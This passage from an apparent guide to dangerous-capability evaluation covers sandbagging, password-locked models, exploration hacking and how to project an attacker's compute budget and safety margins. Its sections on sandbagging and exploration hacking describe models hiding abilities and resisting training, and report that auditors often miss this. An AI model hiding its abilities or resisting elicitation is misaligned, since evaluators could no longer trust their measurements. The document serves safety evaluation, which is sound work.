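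RL could still recover most of the ability with only poor demonstrations, provided the demonstrations were good enough to get training started and evaluators could recognise a good answer. This matters most for a model that is more capable than anyone who could write examples for it.

### Newer and harder controls

Greenblatt and colleagues used models that are small by current standards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a model ten times larger and made the test adversarial. One team produced five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team had to find out which ones. AISI led the work, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

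The investigators were bad at detecting sandbagging, correctly classifying one model in five without training the models and two in five with training. Recovering the hidden ability was much easier, since one correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the investigators couldn't treat an increase as proof of sandbagging. This doesn't matter for an inability argument, because a developer needs the highest score and doesn't need to know why the first one was lower.

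The type of training mattered a great deal. Training against refusals did not bring the ability back, nor did demonstrations from tasks on which the model wasn't sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on some problems unlocked others, but given these results, evaluators shouldn't count on such transfer. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, evaluators train on the same kind of task as the evaluation. They warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for reasons of their own. Their tests also had clear right answers and required correct demonstrations, which may be impossible to supply for an ability that no person or trusted model has.

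Two successes are also very few. If the two controls were a random sample of the ways a model might hide an ability, a procedure that recovered the ability in both could still miss it in up to 78% of cases, at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for a row of failed runs. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 successes without a miss.

This miss rate determines how much a flat curve should lower a developer's estimate that its model is hiding a dangerous ability. Suppose the developer initially puts that chance at 20%. Assume also that the curve would always be flat if the model lacked the ability. If the procedure misses hidden abilities 10% of the time, a flat curve reduces the chance to about 2%. If it misses them 78% of the time, the chance falls only to about 16%.

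Researchers have since built controls that are harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses two password-locked models. The second was trained further so that its internal workings also change when the password is missing, which is meant to make it more resistant to elicitation. The study does not use the password to develop its elicitation method, which would be cheating, because an evaluator who knows the password, it notes, has no need for elicitation.

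A control with a hidden ability doesn't test whether an attacker could teach the model something new. A handful of examples can release the ability already present in a password-locked model, but a model that has never learned to exploit a certain kind of flaw may need thousands. Fine-tuning can release an existing ability or teach a new one, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing the two.

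*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a more practical test, in which researchers train only a fraction of the parameters they would normally adjust. Google's Gemma 3 had a known tendency to express distress, and training 5% of those parameters brought it out about as fully as training all of them. The researchers had to train at least 25% to teach the same model to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. This suggests that behaviour already present in a model takes less change to bring out than new behaviour takes to teach. But the evidence concerns habits, which may be easier to install or bring out than the ability to carry out a long attack.

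Whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one matters less for misuse. If an attacker has the resources to teach the model a missing skill, the resulting ability is dangerous either way. The developer then needs a curve that extends as far as the attacker's training budget, even if a positive control responded after one example. The control is more relevant for a misaligned model acting on its own, where the main concern is abilities the model already has.

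### When the model works against the training

A model may resist being trained to show an ability. Jang, Falck and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) with models they had built to resist. If a model's score stays flat during RL, the model may lack the ability or may be resisting the training, and more training of the same kind may not reveal which.

RL scores can level off below what the model can do because the model produces its own training data. If it never makes a good attempt, the grader has nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, so a developer can check an RL plateau by also training on correct examples. If the score rises, the plateau was false. If it doesn't, the model is more likely to lack the capability, but the strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the examples and on whether the same procedure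 has worked on control models that resist training.

Most of the evidence about resistance comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary model would do so.

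## Extrapolating from the evaluator's budget to the attacker's

A developer whose scores are still rising when its own budget runs out has to estimate how far an attacker with a larger budget would get. The estimate supplies A in the inequality S + A + M < T. It takes four steps:

1. Name the attacker.
2. List the attacker's money, computation, skill, time and access to the model.
3. Compare each of these with what the evaluators had.
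4. Where the attacker has more, project how much the difference would raise the score.

### Comparing resources one by one

Suppose the invented developer is worried about a criminal group of five people who pay for the public version of the model and have a year to prepare. The table compares them with the developer's six evaluators, who had four weeks. The dollar figures are based on the price of AISI's attempts at The Last Ones, about $80 per 100 million tokens.

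| Resource | Evaluators | Attacker | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per attempt | $8 | $800 | Attacker |
| Computation per attempt | 10 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | Attacker |
| Skill | Six professional security testers | Two experienced intruders, three amateurs | Evaluators |
| Time | 24 person-weeks | 260 person-weeks | Attacker |
| Access | Model without refusals, with fine-tuning | Public version, no fine-tuning | Evaluators |

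The evaluators' lead in skill and access might make up for the attacker's lead in tokens, but nobody can know that without measuring how many points each is worth. Until that is measured, the developer has to project the effect of the extra tokens and time.

Outside evaluators often have much less access and time than this developer's staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many can only send prompts and read the answers, and that they get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can test only the product on sale are even worse off, because its safeguards can hide the model's full ability and its usage limits can leave them with too few runs. An attacker with a year and a few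 paid accounts could easily have more time and computation than such a team.

### A stand-in for the attacker

The most direct way to close a gap in skill or time between evaluators and attackers is to hire more people. Josh Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, calls the result a bounding adversary, a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person it replaces. The stand-in can also be a model. A developer that suspects a model of sandbagging can substitute another that conservatively represents how the real one might behave once in use.

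For human attackers, Clymer reduces the question to comparing labour and skill. The hundred contractors in his example would supply 400 person-weeks of work in a month, more than the hypothetical group of attackers can manage in a year. The developer's six evaluators would need about ten months to match the group. A red team can also read what outside researchers publish about tools and fine-tuning, so it keeps up with lone attackers who rely on the same publications, but it may not keep up with a group that keeps its own discoveries secret.

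No red team can match the work of a whole research community over several years. If 10,000 researchers worked on a published model for three years, a red team would need 390,000 people to match their labour in four weeks. Even that would not be enough, because researchers build on each other's results and use tools that don't exist yet. Clymer therefore uses forecasts or repeated tests to account for later gains.

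Extra staff can't replace computation either. A hundred contractors who must stop every attempt at 10 million tokens still wouldn't see what happens at 1 billion.

### From 10 million tokens to 1 billion

The attacker's budget is two tenfold increases above the developer's. The last doubling added 1.5 points to the score, or about 5 points per tenfold increase, but the gains could stay constant, shrink or grow from there. If d is the number of tenfold increases beyond 10 million tokens, three simple possibilities are:

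- *Constant gains:* 41 + 5d
- *Shrinking gains:* 41 + 5(1 − ½ᵈ), where each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before
- *Growing gains:* 41 + 5(2ᵈ − 1), where each adds twice as much as the one before

| Tokens per attempt | Constant gains | Shrinking gains | Growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36.0 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| 5 million | 39.5 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| 10 million | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
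| 100 million | 46.0 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 billion | 51.0 | 44.8 | 56.0 |
| 10 billion | 56.0 | 45.4 | 76.0 |

At 1 billion tokens, the model would score 51% with constant gains, about 45% with shrinking gains and 56% with growing gains. All three scores are below the threshold of 60%, leaving 9, 15 and 4 points respectively for the safety margin M. How much it matters if the developer has underestimated the attacker's budget also depends on how gains change. With shrinking gains, the score never passes 46%. With constant gains, it reaches 60% at about 63 billion tokens. With growing gains, it reaches 60% at about 1.8 billion, less than twice the assumed budget.

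These curves are hard to distinguish using scores close to the cap. At 5 million tokens, the curves differ by at most 0.6 points. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 15 would succeed between 5 million and 10 million tokens if gains were constant, about 12 if they were shrinking and about 9 if they were growing. The developer observed 15 successes, but it would see at least that many 19% of the time if gains were shrinking and 6% if they were growing.

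Scores further from the cap are more informative. The developer already has the scores at 1 million tokens, because its existing attempts record when each success came. A score near 38.5 would point to growing gains, while one near 36 would fit either constant or shrinking gains. To tell those two apart, the developer has to run tests above the cap, for example at 100 million tokens, where shrinking gains would give a score of 43.5 and constant gains would give 46.

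Continuing all 590 unsuccessful attempts to 100 million tokens would take up to 53 billion tokens, or about $42,000 at the assumed price. Continuing a random 200 of them would cost about $14,000. The developer could then expect about 8 more successes if gains shrink, or 17 if they stay constant. That difference would help distinguish the two cases, although chance could still obscure it.

The length of the failed tasks also helps predict how the score would change above the cap. If many of the failures are on the eight-hour tasks, which AISI's power law suggests need more than 10 million tokens, the score could rise faster above the cap than below it. If most are on short tasks that the model had plenty of tokens to finish, shrinking gains are more plausible.

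Even if the developer knew that gains were constant, it would not know the slope exactly. Its 15 late successes are compatible with a slope of about 3 to 8 points per tenfold increase, which puts the score at 1 billion tokens between 47% and 57%. This range is almost as wide as the spread across the three curves, so a developer that reports only the central figure of 51% makes its projection look much more precise than it is.

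### Spending the tokens on more attempts

The attacker could also split 1 billion tokens into 100 attempts of 10 million each. The evaluators have already made ten attempts at each task, so projecting to 100 attempts covers one tenfold increase instead of two.

An average score of 41% on 100 tasks isn't enough to forecast how many the model would solve with more attempts. If it always solved the same 41 tasks and never solved the other 59, trying again would add nothing. If it solved every task 41% of the time, it would solve nearly all of them within ten attempts each. The forecast depends on how success rates vary between tasks, and particularly on how many tasks have a rate close to zero.

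Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how often repeated attempts would get a model to answer harmful requests. They assume that the success rates of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives a simple rule:

share unsolved after N attempts = share unsolved after n attempts × (n / N)ᵃ

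Here n is the number of attempts the evaluators made, N is the number they want to forecast, and a comes from fitting the distribution to the results. The larger a is, the faster the unsolved share falls.

They made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and forecast how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Under that method, a request that had failed all 100 times had no chance of ever succeeding.

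An error of 1.66 points is small compared with the differences between the three token curves. But the forecasts were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points in one. Such errors are dangerous for an inability argument because they understate what the model can do. The test also covered only a tenfold increase.

In the invented example, suppose the model solved 63 of the 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts, and that a is 0.2. After 100 attempts, the unsolved share would fall from 37% to about 23%, so the attacker would solve about 77 tasks. The developer's threshold of 60 applies to the average score on a single attempt, so the 77 doesn't show that the model has crossed it. If the attacker can retry, the developer also has to set a separate threshold for tasks solved at least once.

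### Why a good fit to a few attempts can mislead

A formula can fit the early results well and still fail later. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain how this happens when the unsolved share is the sum of two terms that fall at different speeds. For example, suppose the share after k attempts is:

0.6 / k + 0.1 / k^0.1

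The first term represents tasks that are usually solved within a few attempts, and the second represents tasks that take many more. The unsolved share falls from 70% after one attempt to 14% after ten. An evaluator who assumed that every tenfold increase in attempts would cut this share by the same factor would forecast 0.6% after 1,000 attempts. The true figure would be 5.1%, because almost all the remaining failures would come from the harder tasks.

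In this case the evaluator overestimates the attacker, which at least errs on the side of caution. The evaluator can instead underestimate the attacker when the measured quantity grows. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proves that if a quantity is a sum of growing power laws, a fit to a small range underestimates later growth, because the fastest-growing part dominates only later. Canale studies the effort needed to align larger models, but the algebra would be the same for an attacker's budget. This is one reason growing gains could look harmless near an evaluator's cap.

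Kazdan and colleagues compared forecasting methods on datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, the most common approach, did especially badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. Fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem worked better. The researchers also recommend giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. Whether a model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects the forecast for 1,000 attempts, so the hypothetical developer should spend its extra attempts on the 37 tasks that the model has never solved.

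They could not isolate the benefit of this allocation on their real datasets. In simulations, the allocation helped most when there were many easy problems and a few very hard ones, which seems to describe many dangerous-capability suites reasonably well.

The method can't measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000. It also assumes each attempt is independent of the ones before, so it doesn't cover attackers who study a failure and try something different.

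### Forecasting rare behaviour among many users

When the threat comes from amateurs, thousands of people may try different prompts. Even if each prompt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 100,000 such prompts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare behaviours before anyone observes them. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

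For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of success and the top 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The best of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the best of 1,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

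The forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how effective the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was typically wrong by a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

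Errors of that size are tolerable when estimating whether the chance of a harmful answer is one in a billion or one in a thousand, but they would make the method useless for predicting whether a benchmark score will be 51% or 56%. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. Most of the other misuse tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate but further from what an attacker wants.

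The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, so they don't account for attackers who change their prompts in response to failures. The experiments increased the number of prompts by a factor of a thousand at most. Jones and colleagues and Feng and colleagues mostly tested whether a model would give a forbidden answer, which depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. The errors they reported therefore don't show how accurately a developer could forecast success on long cyber tasks.

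### What an attacker could gain for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a hypothetical attacker could achieve on a fixed budget. The attacker had eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, costing less than $36, and no help from human experts or stronger models. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and the test was 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition.

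The attacker could make repeated attempts, allow more rounds of action in each attempt, have the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, train the model on its own successes, or have it redesign its scaffold. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method raised this to over 81%.

Part of the gain comes from counting success differently, since the improved agent could try a task several times and the original figure is for one attempt. But rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than just retrying, and it needed only one extra step from the model. Forecasts based on independent attempts would therefore have underestimated this attacker.

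The result also depends on whether the target lets the attacker retry freely. An attacker who has a copy of a program can reset it after every failure. A live system may lock the account or block the attacker's address, in which case the attacker has to prepare beforehand, for instance by building a practice version of the target and training the model on it. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved results on new tasks of the same kind, but such preparation used more of the budget. They recommend assessing the two situations separately.

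A developer can include this distinction in its list of resources by stating how many tries the attacker gets at the target and whether the attacker can practice. A criminal group with many similar targets also gets more from the money it spends on preparation, because it can reuse the improved model on all of them.

The experiment used only 36 easy tasks and one fairly weak model, so it provides little evidence about how dangerous current models are. But it shows that a curve for a single method can miss a cheaper way to get a higher score. A developer should therefore plot, at each level of spending, the score of the best method it has tried. Wei and colleagues saw diminishing returns from more attempts and more rounds, and they recommend that evaluators increase both until the score levels off and publish evidence that it has.

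### What a curve over tokens leaves out

Even if the hypothetical developer had run its model up to 1 billion tokens and no longer needed to extrapolate, it would know only how the model performs on its own with that budget. It still wouldn't know what the criminal group could do, because the group's members would be working alongside the model.

An experienced intruder can read the model's failed attempts, notice that it has overlooked a server and tell it where to look. Such a hint might save hundreds of millions of tokens or let the model solve a task it would never have solved alone. Evaluators can measure part of this effect by having their own experts intervene in a sample of attempts. The measurement is convincing for attackers no more skilled than those experts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the best evidence about what states can do is classified, so a developer may not be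 able to fill in the skill row for a state at all.

They also argue that skilled attackers may have little reason to spend heavily on eliciting a model that can do no more than they can. This makes a large state budget less of a concern for weak models. The argument fails if the model offers new abilities or lets the attacker automate attacks at scale, which it can do even if it is worse than a human expert at each attack.

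Stealing the weights changes several rows of the table, because the attacker can then fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and run it without usage limits or monitoring. A projection over tokens then has to start from the fine-tuned model's score and may need a different slope. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could already steal frontier weights.

Better methods can raise the whole curve. Naptime's scaffold added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score. At 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the same gain would take more than 13 tenfold increases, far beyond anyone's budget. A method can also make the curve steeper, since a scaffold that keeps better notes lets the model use longer attempts. If a new scaffold left the invented model's score at 41% but raised its slope from 5 to 8 points, the score at 1 billion tokens would be 57% instead of 51%.

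As token prices fall, an attacker with the same budget moves further along the curve. If the price halved, the group's $800 would buy 2 billion tokens. With constant gains, that would add only 1.5 points to the score. With growing gains, the score would rise from 56% to just over 60%, and the model would cross the threshold even though neither it nor the attacker's dollar budget had changed.

Later price cuts belong in M rather than A, so the projection should include a date and the budget in both dollars and tokens. The developer can then update it when prices fall.

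### When the evaluators have the advantage

Evaluators inside a company can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, switch off the filters that screen its answers, and train the model on the dangerous task. They can also reset the test environment and tell the model whether its answer is correct. Attackers who use the public product may have none of these advantages.

Suppose the invented developer fine-tunes its model on similar cyber tasks and the score at 10 million tokens rises from 41% to 47%. If the criminal group can't fine-tune the model, its projected score at 1 billion tokens is still 51% with constant gains, because S has risen by 6 points and A has fallen from 10 to 4. The fine-tuning replaces part of the projection with a measurement only if the attacker can't fine-tune.

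If the group obtained the weights and the slope stayed the same, it could reach 57%, which would leave the developer 3 points for M instead of 9. Barnett and Thiergart say that if a safety case depends on the evaluators' special access, the weights need strong protection against theft.

If the public version scored 35% because it declined some tasks, the developer still couldn't start the attacker's projection at 35%. Refusals aren't evidence of inability, and an attacker who got around them would immediately recover the points lost to them.

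## How margins are expressed and how large the measured gaps are

The hypothetical developer projected that a criminal group with 1 billion tokens per attempt would score 51%, against a threshold of 60%. That leaves nine points for the safety margin M. Whether that is enough depends on which uncertainties the margin has to cover and how much other models' scores have risen with further elicitation.

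### What the margin has to cover

A margin can cover four kinds of doubt, and each calls for different evidence.

| Doubt | In the invented example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The 100 tasks may happen to be harder for this model than similar tasks would be | More tasks and more runs |
| Missed elicitation | The group may already have a better scaffold than the evaluators | Trying more methods, contests with other teams |
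| Later gains | Someone may publish a better scaffold next year | Repeating the test |
| Doubt about the threshold | A model that scores 55% may already give the group enough help | Studies of real attacks and of people working with the model |

A developer that publishes only a total margin can't show which uncertainties it covers. Ten points might be more than enough for sampling error but leave no room for gains from a scaffold that appears six months later.

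Whether the model crosses the threshold also depends on how the errors are combined. With ten attempts per task and difficulty spread evenly, the measured 41% has a sampling error of about 6 points in either direction. The projected 51% depends on a slope estimated from only 15 late successes, and a steeper slope could raise it to 57%, a difference of 6 points. Adding both errors to 51% gives 63%, which is above the threshold, but this assumes that both reach their upper limits at once. If the errors are independent, the usual rule combines them as √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, and the total is 59.5%, which is below the threshold.

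METR handled this problem well in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's time horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It then projected forward from about two months before the release, in case OpenAI was already using a similar model internally by then. The worst-case figure of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 is the 97.5th percentile of these projections, about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Doubling the top of the measured interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, every four months (the faster of METR's two trends) over the same seven months would give a higher figure, nearly 20 hours, because it combines two pessimistic assumptions.

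### When the same doubt counts twice

Adding together the worst cases for separate uncertainties overstates the total. A developer can also overstate it by counting the same uncertainty twice. For example, if the framework's writers lowered the threshold T from 70% to 60% because they were unsure where danger begins, the evaluators shouldn't add another ten points to M for the same reason.

Double counting is harder to spot between A and M. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a finished model. In one, the model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best, which uses about 200 times as much computation per answer. If a developer takes the gain from this technique as its allowance for missed elicitation, and also projects what the attacker gains by using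 100 times as many tokens, it counts much of the same computation twice.

Time horizons grow from one model to the next because of bigger training runs, better post-training and better scaffolds. A margin of six months of progress therefore already includes some improvement in elicitation. Adding a separate allowance for better scaffolds over the same six months would count some of that improvement twice.

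The same caution applies to multiplying factors. *Frontier Lag* illustrates how a test's shortcomings could compound. If there are nine and each preserves 90% of a model's performance, 39% remains; if each preserves 95%, 63% remains. The paper's worked example, with factors drawn partly from published comparisons, leaves about 12%. The paper warns that treating the factors as independent is a simplification, because one kind of elicitation can make up for the lack of another. It also notes that four of its factors come from comparisons in which the model changed too. Anyone who used those four as pure elicitation factors and then allowed separately for newer models would count the improvement in models twice.

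Methods can also reinforce each other instead of overlapping. Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often benefit more from the same enhancement. Adding separate allowances for a larger model and a better prompt could therefore produce too small a margin. The safest remedy is to test the combination, because the developer then doesn't have to guess how its parts interact.

### Points, hours, computation and months

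Score points are the easiest unit to use, since the threshold is usually a score. But a point means little outside its suite. If the developer added 100 easy tasks that the model always solves to a 100-task suite, the same gain on the original tasks would be worth half as many points, even though the model hadn't changed.

METR tried to avoid this in its 2024 protocol by sorting tasks into levels according to how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 holds tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes (METR rounds this to 15), and so on up to level 6, with tasks of 64 to 256 hours. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages. The sum, L, converts into a time horizon H in hours:

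H = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model solves all the tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. These rates add up to an L of 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding easy tasks to a level no longer inflates L, because each level counts equally however many tasks it has.

Each level multiplies the horizon by 4, so half a level doubles it and two levels multiply it by 16. A margin that sounds small in levels is therefore large in hours. A model could gain half a level by raising its success rate by 50 percentage points on one level or by 10 points on each of five.

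METR now calculates the horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding the length at which it crosses 50%. The two methods agree if success falls off symmetrically around that length on a logarithmic scale, but they can give very different results for a model with uneven performance. In its protocol, METR gives the example of a model that fails 40% of level 2 tasks but solves 20% of level 6 tasks, and warns evaluators to treat the model's score of 2.8 hours as misleading.

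Time horizons given in hours look more precise than they are. METR (2026), in a post on the limits of time horizons, puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also differ between fields. They are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A margin based on METR's software tasks may therefore be quite wrong for laboratory work.

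The third unit is training compute. Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement as follows:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, one technique for checking mathematical solutions raised a model's score by 8 points. Without the technique, a model trained with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher than the first model's original score. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the technique had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

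Compute-equivalent gain lets a developer compare a new prompt with a bigger training run, which helps it decide how far to scale before the next test. But a high figure can mean that extra training compute does little for the task, not that the enhancement is powerful. If ten times the compute adds only one point on a benchmark, a five-point enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 100,000. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem when their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, and they call some of their estimates implausibly high.

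A margin is easiest to explain to a board of directors in months of progress. In its January update of the time-horizon estimates, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a margin of one doubling equals three to four months of progress. Months suit a margin that has to last until the next model or test, but they suit a fixed model less well because it doesn't benefit from the larger training runs behind much of the trend.

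Converting the invented margin into all of these units takes two more assumptions. The first is that the suite has 20 tasks in each of METR's first five levels, so L is five times the score and a ten-point gain doubles the horizon. The second is that the developer's earlier models gained 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Margin | Adjusted score | Increase in time horizon | Increase in effective compute | Months of progress |
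|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 59% | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 2.3 to 3.4 |
| 9 points | 60% | 1.9 times | 4 times | 2.6 to 3.9 |
| 25 points | 76% | 5.7 times | 46 times | 7.3 to 10.8 |

A nine-point margin is smaller than it sounds. It corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in the time horizon, which is slightly less than the usual error in METR's own measurements, and it would last about three months. A developer should probably report its margin in at least two units, since each unit shows a weakness that is not visible in the others.

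### METR's adjustment and the one-hour mark

METR's 2024 protocol adjusts a measured score by an amount that depends on what the developer plans to do next. A developer that plans to train a successor with more effective compute has to estimate the successor's ability, because the developer will hold the successor's weights too. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning. METR suggests measuring how the horizon grows with effective compute and with elicitation effort, and calculating the adjustment from those measurements. It doesn't prescribe a number of points for either case.

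METR offered one judgement that it called very conservative. If evaluators followed the protocol and measured a horizon below one hour, METR said it seemed unlikely that holding, using or deploying the model would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The judgement also covered building an improved version with up to four times the effective compute.

METR said it could not yet defend any general mapping from scores to safeguards, so it set the mark far enough below any plausible danger that a fourfold scale-up wouldn't matter. This judgement covers only AI systems that carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without people as the bottleneck. The invented developer's measured score of 41% corresponds to a horizon of just 17 minutes, but the developer can't rely on that judgement because its threat is a group of people who steer the model.

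Leading models have since passed the one-hour mark. METR's January 2026 estimates put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Developers of such models can no longer rely on the models being far from dangerous capabilities, so they need a threshold they can defend and a margin supported by evidence.

### What the early experiments found

Much of the discussion of margins goes back to two pieces of work from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now obsolete.

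METR built a series of agents from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, answering research questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off. With the same basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% (±2 points) of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points). METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably from unrounded scores, and says it is comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

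METR then tried to improve the released version itself. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one of them. The score rose by 8 points to 38% (again give or take 6 points), but the gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

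METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has trained it competently as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because its team could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks were also ordinary ones that OpenAI had probably already worked on, so dangerous tasks might have more easy gains left.

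Other features of the experiment push the estimates up. METR chose tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 25-point gap therefore mainly reflects testing a model before anyone has trained it to act as an agent, which few developers would do today.

Davidson and colleagues expressed gains as equivalent increases in training compute rather than in points. Most of the enhancements they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which means many people besides the developer could afford it.

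Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds, so AISI's range of five to twenty times the training compute has no firm upper limit, although people often repeat it as if it did. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and often knew only that a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. For instance, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine outperformed GPT-3, which had about 20 times its training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute.

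These gains don't necessarily multiply, so two enhancements worth five times each may not be worth 25 times together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several enhancements target the same task, but found too few studies to check.

For the hypothetical developer, a fivefold gain would amount to 10.5 points and a twentyfold gain to 19.5, so even the low end of the range exceeds the nine points available. This estimate is too pessimistic if the developer's model already reasons step by step and uses tools well, as current models generally do. The survey counted both as enhancements, and a model that already has them can't gain from them again.

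### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies show that the gap varies greatly between models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold let the model act, look at the result and act again. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting.

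On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Among the three Claude models, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, which contradicts Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. A developer therefore can't assume that it can use a smaller margin as its models improve.

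The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap fell to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, and no model had its reasoning mode switched on. Chance alone tends to produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores. Most importantly, a safety margin has to cover the gap between the best scaffold the evaluators tried and the best one available to an attacker. An evaluator who had tried all three scaffolds would already have the 28-point gain in their results.

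An older model had a gap of similar size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation, according to a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that Starace cites.

METR, however, found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds. In its preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a simple loop, while GPT-5 did better with a scaffold that proposes and rates several actions. Starace found roughly the reverse for Claude Opus 4.7, although the tasks and scaffolds differed. METR's researcher also doubted that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex would more than double the horizon. But even a smaller gain, say 1.9 times, would use up the invented developer's whole margin.

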